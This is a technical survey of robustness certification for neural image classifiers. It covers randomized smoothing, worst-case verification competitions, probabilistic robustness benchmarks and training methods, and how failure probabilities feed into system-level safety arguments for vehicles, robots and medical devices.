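Suppose σ = 0.5, δ = 0.001 and all n noisy copies receive class A. The zero-failure rule gives p_A = δ^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.9.

| Samples, all in agreement | p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
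| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in samples makes 1 − p_A about ten times smaller, but the tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply that this raises Φ⁻¹(p_A) only slightly. Doubling the radius from 1.9 to 3.8 would take about 6 × 10¹⁴ samples. Doubling σ would also double the radius without extra samples, but only if the base network still classified the much noisier copies correctly.

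The radius shrinks quickly as the classifier assigns more copies to another class. It falls to about 1.1 if 1% of the 100,000 copies receive another class, and to 0.41 if 20% do.

### What the certificate covers

In the example, no perturbation shorter than 1.9 changes the smoothed classifier's prediction, even if an attacker knows everything about the network. The 0.1% is the chance that unlucky samples made p_A too high, not the fraction of perturbations that succeed. Zhao therefore treats randomized smoothing as a method for worst-case robustness.

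The same 100,000 runs support two different claims, each with 99.9% confidence:

- The base network's failure probability under this noise is below 0.00007.
- The smoothed classifier's worst-case radius is at least 1.9.

Randomized smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier, so a system that relies on the certificate has to use the vote for its predictions (*Position*, 2025). The base network gets no worst-case guarantee and may have an adversarial example very close to x, as long as such points are too rare to change the result of the vote.

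Predicting takes fewer samples than certifying. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies. Their procedure abstains if the leading class isn't clearly ahead, which keeps the chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's prediction below δ. It abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions by choosing a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius. This can bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure often abstains, even though the true majority hasn't changed. To prevent this, a tester can certify a smaller radius within which class A keeps a clear lead. In the example, class A keeps at least 60% of the vote for perturbations up to length 1.78.

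### Certified accuracy since 2019

Smoothing needs a base network that can classify noisy images, which look very different from ordinary training images. Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. Salman and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* applied a new certification procedure, LVM-RS, to Carlini and colleagues' models. The table compares certified accuracies at several Euclidean radii.

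| Dataset and radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues, best version | Carlini and colleagues | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 81% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 63% | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 40% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 28% | 25.5% | 27.4% |

Diffusion models greatly improved the results for small radii on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the best figures in the table are still from 2019. Those figures benefit from pre-training or extra unlabelled images, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. However, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also lists a 2019 method as the best for CIFAR-10 radii below 0.5, and claims new records at 0.75 and 1.0, with gains of 2.7% and 3.8%.

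At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, LVM-RS certifies 53.9% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network with two billion weights. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where LVM-RS certifies 60.2% at a radius of 0.5 and LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42.

Each figure in the table uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a column. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got their best result with σ = 0.25, and that classifier was right on 67% of clean images. At radius 3.0 they needed σ = 1.0, which reduced clean accuracy to 44%.

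*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids this compromise by choosing σ separately for each input. The Lipschitz proof assumes that σ stays the same when the input is perturbed, so one smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then uses that σ to classify the input and certify a radius for its prediction. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities add up.

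On CIFAR-10, this method improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with input-dependent noise by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1.0. For example, a relative gain of 15.7% from a starting accuracy of 30% is less than five percentage points. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

### The cost of each certificate

With 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. LVM-RS takes about seven seconds per image on either dataset, using 100,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

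Lipschitz networks are much faster to certify than smoothed ones because they need only one run per image. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff*, that run took 0.004 seconds, while smoothing the same network with 10,000 samples took 0.9 seconds per image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared the two kinds of certificate on a Lipschitz network that labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing gave the better certificate only with more than 1,000 samples, which made it about 2,000 times slower.

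Some recent methods are designed to avoid most of the sampling. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace much of it with calculations on the network's class probabilities. They report that their method preserves the formal guarantee, reduces the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. *RRISE* explores using a surrogate model to estimate a new input's radius, so that certifying the input no longer takes many runs of the network.

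### Small changes to every pixel

The certificate is much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all d coordinates by s moves the input a Euclidean distance of s√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For R = 1.9, the ℓ∞ radius is about nine of the 256 brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image and slightly more than one level on an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates.

This conversion can't be improved for Gaussian noise, because Cohen and colleagues proved that p_A alone cannot certify any region larger than the Euclidean ball, and the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside it has radius R/√d. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this simple conversion nevertheless achieved state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness.

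Other noise distributions with independent coordinates have a similar problem. If a perturbation adds s to every coordinate, the image's average brightness rises by s, while the noise changes that average by only about σ/√d. A base network that used only average brightness could therefore distinguish the two images unless σ was roughly as large as s√d. For a change of eight levels on an ImageNet image, s√d is about 12. Even if the base network gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, Gaussian smoothing would need σ = 3.2 to certify this change, more than three times the full range from black to white.

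Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. A 224 × 224 image has 16 pixels for each pixel of a 56 × 56 image, and averaging each group of 16 reduces the noise by a factor of four. If σ can therefore be four times as large, the Euclidean radius also grows fourfold, while the ℓ∞ radius stays the same as at the lower resolution.

### Errors across many certificates

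Each certificate has a chance of up to δ of being wrong. With δ = 0.001, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average, so the expected error in certified accuracy is at most 0.1 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. A service that certifies a million images a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates daily on average.

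For all 10,000 certificates to hold together with 99.9% confidence, each one needs δ = 10⁻⁷. This lowers the largest radius in the example only from 1.91 to 1.80, so there is little reason to accept the weaker claim, 99.9% confidence in each certificate separately, in a safety argument.

A subtler error can arise with more than two classes. The basic formula assumes that all the votes against class A go to a single rival. If p_B is an upper bound on the probability of every other class, a better radius is

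(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the formula that uses both p_A and p_B gives a radius of 0.29, while the basic formula gives none because class A has no majority. But the samples determine which class is the runner-up, so the bounds for all classes have to hold simultaneously.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier work had divided δ by two instead of by the number of classes, which doesn't guarantee the stated confidence. Dividing δ by ImageNet's 1,000 classes is valid but gives a smaller radius. To reduce this loss, they use a first sample to merge the rare classes into a single group, which typically leaves three to five groups to bound.

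### Rounding errors

The proof assumes that the noise is added exactly, but floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers. The last binary digits of a noisy pixel can therefore depend on the original pixel value in a way that exact Gaussian noise doesn't allow. A base network built to read those digits could output one class for noisy copies of the original image and another for noisy copies of a perturbed image, which would make the certificate false. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to do this, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for any base network.

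The problem can be avoided for digital images because their pixel values are whole numbers of brightness levels. Adding exact noise to such a value and then rounding gives the same result as rounding the noise first and then adding it, and integer arithmetic can add the rounded noise without error. The theorem still applies because the rounding can be treated as part of the base network. However, the random number generator must produce the rounded noise with the correct probabilities.

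### Smoothing a network with a known Lipschitz constant

The standard radius accounts for a base network that switches abruptly from one class to another at a flat boundary. A Lipschitz bound rules out such an abrupt switch if the base network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class and the smoothed classifier averages these scores instead of counting votes. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, it can rise from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least 1/L.

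The worst case is then a ramp of width 1/L. In the middle of the ramp, the averaged score changes at a rate of L times the probability that the noise stays on the ramp, which is

L · (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1).

*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff* proves that no averaged score can change faster than this. The bound is lower than both L and the constant from smoothing alone, 1/(σ√(2π)). The gain is greatest when those two are equal. The bound is then 21% lower than either, which makes a radius based on the ordinary Lipschitz constant about 26% larger.

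The paper tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with L = 5. At a radius of 0.25, the Lipschitz bound alone certified 27.2% of images, smoothing alone 28.2% and the combination 39.1%. But all three used the ordinary Lipschitz radius instead of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In this set-up, that radius cannot exceed 0.42 for smoothing alone, so smoothing certified no images at 0.5. The experiment shows that the two bounds reinforce each other, but not that the combination is better than standard smoothing.

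Delattre and colleagues extended the idea to the standard radius. The gain is easy to calculate because averaging a ramp over Gaussian noise gives the same result as averaging an abrupt switch over Gaussian noise plus uniform noise of width 1/L. The Lipschitz bound therefore has the effect of extra noise, but the base network doesn't have to classify noisier inputs. For L = 4, σ = 0.12 and an average score of 0.8, the radius grows from 0.101 to 0.119. At σ = 0.5, it grows by only about 1% because the extra noise is negligible compared with the Gaussian noise.

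A valid certificate also needs a proven value of L. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues estimated a local constant of 19, but the product of the layers' constants was about 10 billion, too large to add anything to the radius. The local estimates are not proven upper bounds, so the researchers describe the resulting certified accuracies as approximations. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the estimate was 4.8 and the product was 6. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the gain is about 8%. The method therefore mainly benefits networks that already have a useful deterministic certificate from a single run.

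## What is gained in scale and what is lost in coverage

Worst-case verifiers can now handle some image classifiers with a few million weights, while sampling works on networks with hundreds of millions. Sampling estimates how often random noise causes an error, but it gives very little information about how far away the nearest error is.

### What worst-case verifiers handle now

The best public record is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the regular track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The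 tool combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,709 problems across the same 16 benchmarks, some in updated versions. If the number was similar in 2025, that year's winner solved about 95% of them. However, 1,080 of the 2,709 problems concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. The table shows some of the harder benchmarks.

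| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | About 20 minutes |

The size of VGG-16 is misleading because some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are heavily simplified, with two or three layers, and they classify only 60% to 62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. In their problems, each colour value can change by one level out of 255.

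The share of problems solved also differs from certified accuracy, because the benchmarks leave out some images. For CIFAR-100, the team that proposed the benchmark removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. For the transformers, it also removed images for which an attack found an adversarial example.

In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, but VGG-16 was still the largest network in the benchmark overview. α,β-CROWN won again. The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers had written in two months with an AI coding agent.

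Even a worst-case proof depends on computer arithmetic. In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules so that a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it exactly violates the property when run in a fixed software environment.

### The extra scale comes from sampling

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured probabilistic robustness on networks as large as ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 307 million weights, about 4,000 times the size of the transformers in the competition. ViT-Large classifies 98.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Measuring its robustness only required running it on noisy images, 100 times per image.

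Stronger statistical claims are also feasible. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs for each ImageNet image, which took about as long as the competition allows for a CIFAR-100 problem.

Probabilistic verifiers that still analyze every layer haven't gained much scale over worst-case verifiers. The largest fully connected network in the tests of PROVEN and BaB-prob had about 12 million weights, and the noise was far smaller than one colour level. Worst-case verifiers, which start from the same linear bounds, also handle networks of roughly this size.

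A tool that samples can appear to have proved a property when it hasn't. SobolBox, which entered the competition in 2025, runs the network on well-spread inputs and then uses optimization to look for the most extreme outputs. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it reports a proof, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It reported 1,122 proofs, more than the tool that came third overall. But the organizers counted 55 of its answers as wrong or missing a required counterexample. When they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that count rose to 437.

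Two other entrants in 2026, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction for networks that are too large for their exact methods. This method uses a random sample to set limits that will contain a new random draw with a stated probability. The NNV team says this gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Rare errors can be very close

Suppose a classifier misclassifies one in a million noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, where the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1. At least half of all noisy copies then lie within a distance of about 0.48 of a misclassified point, although the noise itself typically has length 5.5. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this kind of calculation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect errors under random noise with adversarial examples.

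The calculation uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Enlarging the set of errors by a distance t means adding every point within t of an error. Among all sets with the same probability p, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when enlarged. A half-space of probability p starts at distance σ·|Φ⁻¹(p)| from the clean image, so enlarging it by that distance moves its boundary to the image, and it then contains half of the noise. Any other set of errors with probability p contains at least half of the noise after the same enlargement.

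| Failure probability p | At least half of noisy copies lie this close to an error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.23 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.48 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.70 |
| 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.00 |

Making errors a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², increases this distance by less than half. The distance also doesn't grow much if we consider a larger share of the copies. At p = 10⁻⁶, 99% of them lie within 0.71 of an error.

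The distance equals the certified radius in randomized smoothing when the base network assigns class A to a share 1 − p of noisy copies. It is a lower bound on the size of a perturbation that changes the smoothed classifier's vote, but an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to an error of the base network.

The theorem applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image itself. Suppose a classifier makes errors only at distances above 5.88 from the clean image, and about one noisy copy in a million lands that far away. The clean image is then 5.88 from the nearest error, but a typical noisy copy is only about 0.34 away. For real image classifiers, Ford and colleagues found that attacks reach errors at roughly the distance that a flat boundary would predict from the error rate in noise, so clean images don't seem to have this extra distance from errors.

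An error can also be much closer to the clean image than the table suggests, because a low failure probability doesn't guarantee any minimum distance. A classifier could misclassify every point at a distance between 0.01 and 1.0 from the image, and no feasible number of random draws would reveal it, because almost none would land that close.

A small Lipschitz constant L keeps errors away from the clean image and from each noisy copy by at least that point's margin divided by L. For a linear classifier with L = 2 and a mean margin of 1.0, half of the noisy copies are at least 0.5 from an error. Its failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁷, and by isoperimetry, any classifier with that failure probability has at least half of the noisy copies within 0.5 of an error, so a linear classifier keeps errors as far away as its failure probability allows.

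### The same result for realistic inputs

Isoperimetry also applies to the inputs themselves. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in which a network must tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They proved that if a network misclassifies a small share of a sphere, a typical point on that sphere is close to an error. For example, if the network misclassifies one in ten million points on the inner sphere, at least half of that sphere lies within a distance of about 0.23 from an error, while two random points on it are typically 1.41 apart. One of their networks made no errors on millions of random points, but a search along the sphere still found errors.

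Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, extended the argument to images from a smooth generator. The generator has a Lipschitz constant K, so moving its Gaussian latent vector by t moves the image by at most Kt. Suppose that a classifier assigns ten classes equally often. Within a latent distance t, the share of inputs that have a neighbour with a different label is at least

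1 − 10·Φ(−1.28 − t),

where −1.28 is Φ⁻¹(0.1). This share reaches half at t = 0.36. In a 100-dimensional latent space, two random vectors are about 14 apart, so half of all inputs are relatively close to an input with another label. The result holds for every classifier, including a perfect one.

Some of these label changes are correct because the true class changes too. The result limits how far a prediction can stay constant, but does not show that the new prediction is wrong. It is also weak if K is large, because a small latent step can then change the image considerably.

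### The gap that PRBench measured

PRBench contains 229 trained models, covering seven datasets, ten network architectures and 13 training methods. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The attack column uses AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and covers all test images. The noise column shows how often predictions stayed the same under uniform noise of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) in each coordinate, and covers only images the network classifies correctly without noise.

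| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Survival under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-18, uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 98.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% |

Testing with noise alone would show little difference between the first two ResNets and the third, but AutoAttack succeeded on every image for the first two and failed on nearly half for the third. Going from ResNet-18 to a network 26 times larger improved robustness to noise but gave no protection against the attack.

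PRBench also counts the images whose predictions stay the same on at least a given share of noise draws. With standard training, about 5% of the correctly classified images failed on more than a tenth of their draws. These images account for at least 47% of all failures, so the average of 97.6% describes few images well.

The averages are reliable because they combine hundreds of thousands of runs, but the figures for single images are rougher because each comes from only 100 draws. Even if none of those draws changes the prediction, the zero-failure rule shows only that the failure probability for that image is below 6.7%, with 99.9% confidence. An image with a true failure probability of 2% has a 40% chance of being counted among those whose prediction holds in at least 99% of draws. The benchmark is useful for comparing training methods, but it can't show whether any image has a failure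 probability near 10⁻⁴.

### Training for most perturbations

Standard training minimizes the loss on clean images, and noise training minimizes the average loss over random perturbations. Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst perturbation that an attack can find, which usually lowers clean accuracy. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise that protects against most perturbations and ignores the worst ones, which make up a chosen fraction ρ of the total.

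The method's ideal objective is a quantile, the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. Suppose that the loss at one image is 0.1 for 95% of perturbations and 3 for the other 5%. The average loss is 0.245 and the worst is 3. With ρ = 0.1, the quantile is 0.1, because the 5% with high loss fall within the 10% that the method can ignore. With ρ = 0.01, the method can ignore only 1%, so the quantile is 3.

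Quantiles are hard to minimize by gradient descent, so Robey and colleagues used the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, so it is never smaller than the quantile. It can be written as

CVaR = minimum over α of { α + E[max(0, loss − α)] / ρ },

and a program can estimate it from random perturbations. In the example with ρ = 0.1, half of the worst tenth has a loss of 3 and half has a loss of 0.1, so the CVaR is 1.55. The surrogate therefore still penalizes perturbations that the quantile would ignore.

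PRBench used 20 random perturbations per image, as in the original set-up. With ρ = 0.1, the estimate averages the worst two. With ρ = 0.01, it uses only the worst one, so it usually misses most of the worst 1%.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents the method as a way to balance average and worst-case performance, with experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and MNIST. In PRBench's CIFAR-10 test, the ResNet-18 trained with CVaR had 89.9% clean accuracy. Its predictions held under 98.7% of noise draws at radius 0.03, compared with 99.1% for plain noise training. One pass through the training data took 61 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for noise training and 22 to 36 seconds for adversarial training.

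The CVaR network also shows the danger of relying on one attack. Its accuracy was 33.5% under a 20-step PGD attack but zero under another standard attack, by Carlini and Wagner.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines one distribution that favours points close to the original image and another that favours points where the classifier's loss is high. Adversarial examples come from the overlap between the two, so training pushes the distributions apart. The paper proves a lower bound on probabilistic robustness in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

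The bound is simpler than it looks. When one writes out the divergence, the normalizing constant and the entropy term in the theorem cancel, which leaves

p ≤ (average loss under the noise) / (smallest loss at any error).

By Markov's inequality, the probability of error, p, is at most the average loss divided by the smallest loss an error can have. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. When the network misclassifies an input, that probability is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore shows that p is at most about 10%. Proving p ≤ 10⁻⁴ this way would require an average loss below 0.00007.

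Improving the bound means reducing the average loss under random noise, which is also the aim of noise training. Probabilistic adversarial training differs in how it chooses perturbations. It favors those with high losses, drawing them in proportion to e^(c·loss) times the noise density, and then weights each one in proportion to e^(−c·loss). For a single image and many draws, the two factors cancel and the gradient is the same as in noise training, but with few draws the results can differ.

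Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe the method as a scaled form of adversarial training because it gives extreme examples less weight. With c = 1, a perturbation with a loss of 3 gets about a twelfth of the weight of one with a loss of 0.5. They report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness and that the same weights can improve ordinary adversarial training. Plain noise training with equal computation is the most informative comparison because it has the same underlying objective.

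### Does adversarial training already solve the problem?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from PRBench that probabilistic robustness "comes for free" with adversarial training, and they cautiously suggest that separate training methods for it may have little practical value. In their tests, adversarial training gave the highest survival under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, and its advantage grew when the noise was larger than in training.

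However, survival counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training makes that group smaller. Multiplying clean accuracy by survival gives the share of all test cases in which the network is right both with and without noise. The last two columns of the table show this product for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with uniform test noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Survival, noise 0.03 | Survival, noise 0.12 | Right both times, 0.03 | Right both times, 0.12 |
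|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |

AT-PR picks the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it, and KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities most. At the training radius of 0.03, even standard training is nine percentage points more accurate than PGD training. At 0.12, four times that radius, PGD training only matches Gaussian noise training, while KL-PGD and AT-PR do about three points better.

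For ViT-Large, adversarial training has no advantage on this measure even at 0.12. The model is correct both times in 86.7% of cases with standard training, 85.6% with PGD training and 89.1% with uniform noise training.

Zhang and colleagues left out images that the network already misclassifies because, they argue, being "robustly wrong" has no value. They found that the evaluation code of Robey and colleagues counted such images as robust if the wrong prediction survived the noise. They also quote another paper's view that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. But that would mean keeping these images in the average with a score of zero, which would produce the last two columns of the table.

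The reported generalization gaps, the differences between results on training and test images, seem to include misclassified images. For PGD training, the gap is 11.4 percentage points at radius 0.03. Survival on the test images was 99.6%, so if both figures covered only correctly classified images, the gap could be at most 0.4 points. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from ordinary accuracy, which tends to be higher on training images.

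The claim that probabilistic robustness comes free therefore holds for survival but not for overall performance. Adversarial training is a good choice if the noise may be much stronger than expected or if the network must also resist attacks. If the only concern is mild noise of a known kind, noise training gives more correct answers and takes about a tenth of the time per pass.

### Counting failures or ruling them out

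For benign noise, the failure probability p is the right measure, and isoperimetry gives a further reason to prefer it to the distance from an error. Reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would prevent 999 of every 1,000 failures caused by a camera's noise, but it would raise the upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy to an error only from 0.48 to 0.60. A tester who required every noisy copy to be at least 0.75 from an error would fail the classifier at both values of p and miss the improvement.

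Robustness against an adversary depends on whether any allowed perturbation causes an error, because an attacker can search for one. AutoAttack found one for every image on the ordinary ResNet-18. Even an attacker limited to random perturbations can keep trying. If each attempt has probability p = 10⁻⁶ of causing an error, a million attempts give a 63% chance of success, and the attacker can reuse any perturbation that works.

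Even when nobody is attacking, a worst-case proof has an advantage over a failure probability, which holds only for its stated noise distribution. If no perturbation of length up to r changes the prediction, the result holds for all noise within that length, whatever its distribution, including correlated noise that the tester didn't anticipate. For now, this advantage applies mainly to very small disturbances, because the radii that verifiers can prove for large image classifiers are much smaller than ordinary sensor noise.

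## What the guarantees can justify in deployment

An engineer who wants to use a neural network in a vehicle or a medical device has to show how rarely the whole system will cause harm. Most of the guarantees so far concern the network alone, often at a single input. As Zhao stresses, safety is a property of the whole system, which may also include backup sensors, fail-safes and human oversight. To turn a failure probability at one image into a safety claim, the engineer has to average over the inputs the system will receive, convert the result into failures per demand or per hour, and account for the other components. Each step relies on an assumption that the network's certificate can't justify.

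### Averaging over the operational profile

The distribution of inputs that a system meets in use is its operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, built a reliability model on it. They divide the input space into small cells. If wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, the overall misclassification probability is

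λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

Here λᵢ counts wrong answers, whereas the failure probability p counts changed predictions. If the noise is too weak to change an image's true class, the network can misclassify a noisy image only if it misclassifies the clean image or the noise changes its prediction. The overall error rate is therefore at most the clean error rate plus the average of p. The ViT-Large network in PRBench misclassifies 1.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. That is 15,000 errors per million inputs, while an average p of 10⁻⁴ adds at most 100.

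The model rests on six assumptions:

- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- A minimum distance separates images of different classes, and the available data reveal it.
- The data follow the operational profile.
- All inputs in a cell have the same true label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not follow the profile, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples for each class.

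The assumption about random guessing can also hide errors. When a cell contains no data, the method takes the network's most common answer there as the true label, so an empty cell in which the network is always wrong counts as free of errors. In a two-dimensional test problem with 62,500 cells, the method estimated λ at 0.49%, although the test error was 1.8%. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ, so the method's estimate is probably too low.

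The reported upper confidence limit of 0.4899% also looks too low. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give 0.88%. The reported limit is correct only if the column labelled variance contains standard deviations.

For images, Zhao and colleagues compressed the inputs to 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10 and checked only the most probable cells. For CIFAR-10, they checked 23,000 cells at 6.7 seconds each. Dividing just the range from −2 to 2 in each of the 16 dimensions into cells of that size would give about 10²⁴ cells. The method estimated λ at 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%, and gave no confidence limit. They suggest counting every unchecked cell as a failure as one safe option, but if the checked cells hold 99% of the profile, the resulting bound can't fall below 1%.

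A simpler method is to draw new labelled inputs from the profile, add noise and count the errors. This avoids the cells and most of the assumptions, but the tester still needs the right profile and many correct labels.

### Failures per demand and per hour

Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control, from systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. The usual measure is failures per hour for continuous systems and the probability of failure per demand for on-demand systems.

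Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion for a continuous system. If it processes K inputs per hour and each fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt).

A camera that takes ten frames per second produces a million frames in 28 hours, so p = 10⁻⁴ means 100 expected failures in that time. Aircraft requirements are far stricter. Butler and Finelli calculate that p must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight at ten inputs per second.

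Few real systems fail because of one wrong frame, so the next step must consider the rest of the design. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) breaks a safety target for the whole system into requirements for its components. Suppose a warehouse robot may hit a person at most once in a million hours, and someone steps into its path once every ten hours. The robot may fail to stop on at most one of 100,000 such occasions. If a laser scanner misses one person in 100 and fails independently of the camera, the camera may miss up to one person in 1,000.

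This allowance is wrong if the sensors' failures are not independent. If dust affects both sensors, so that the camera misses half of the people the scanner misses, the robot fails on one occasion in 200. That is 500 times the target rate, however well the camera works in clean air.

The requirement for a single frame also depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose the camera takes ten frames of each person and the robot stops if the network recognizes a person in any of them. If errors in different frames were independent, a network that missed the person in half of all frames would meet the target, because 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. If all ten frames always give the same result, the network can miss the person in only one frame in 1,000.

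### Errors that come in runs

Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs often change gradually and can stay for a while in a region where the software fails. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, and operating conditions can become steadily harder.

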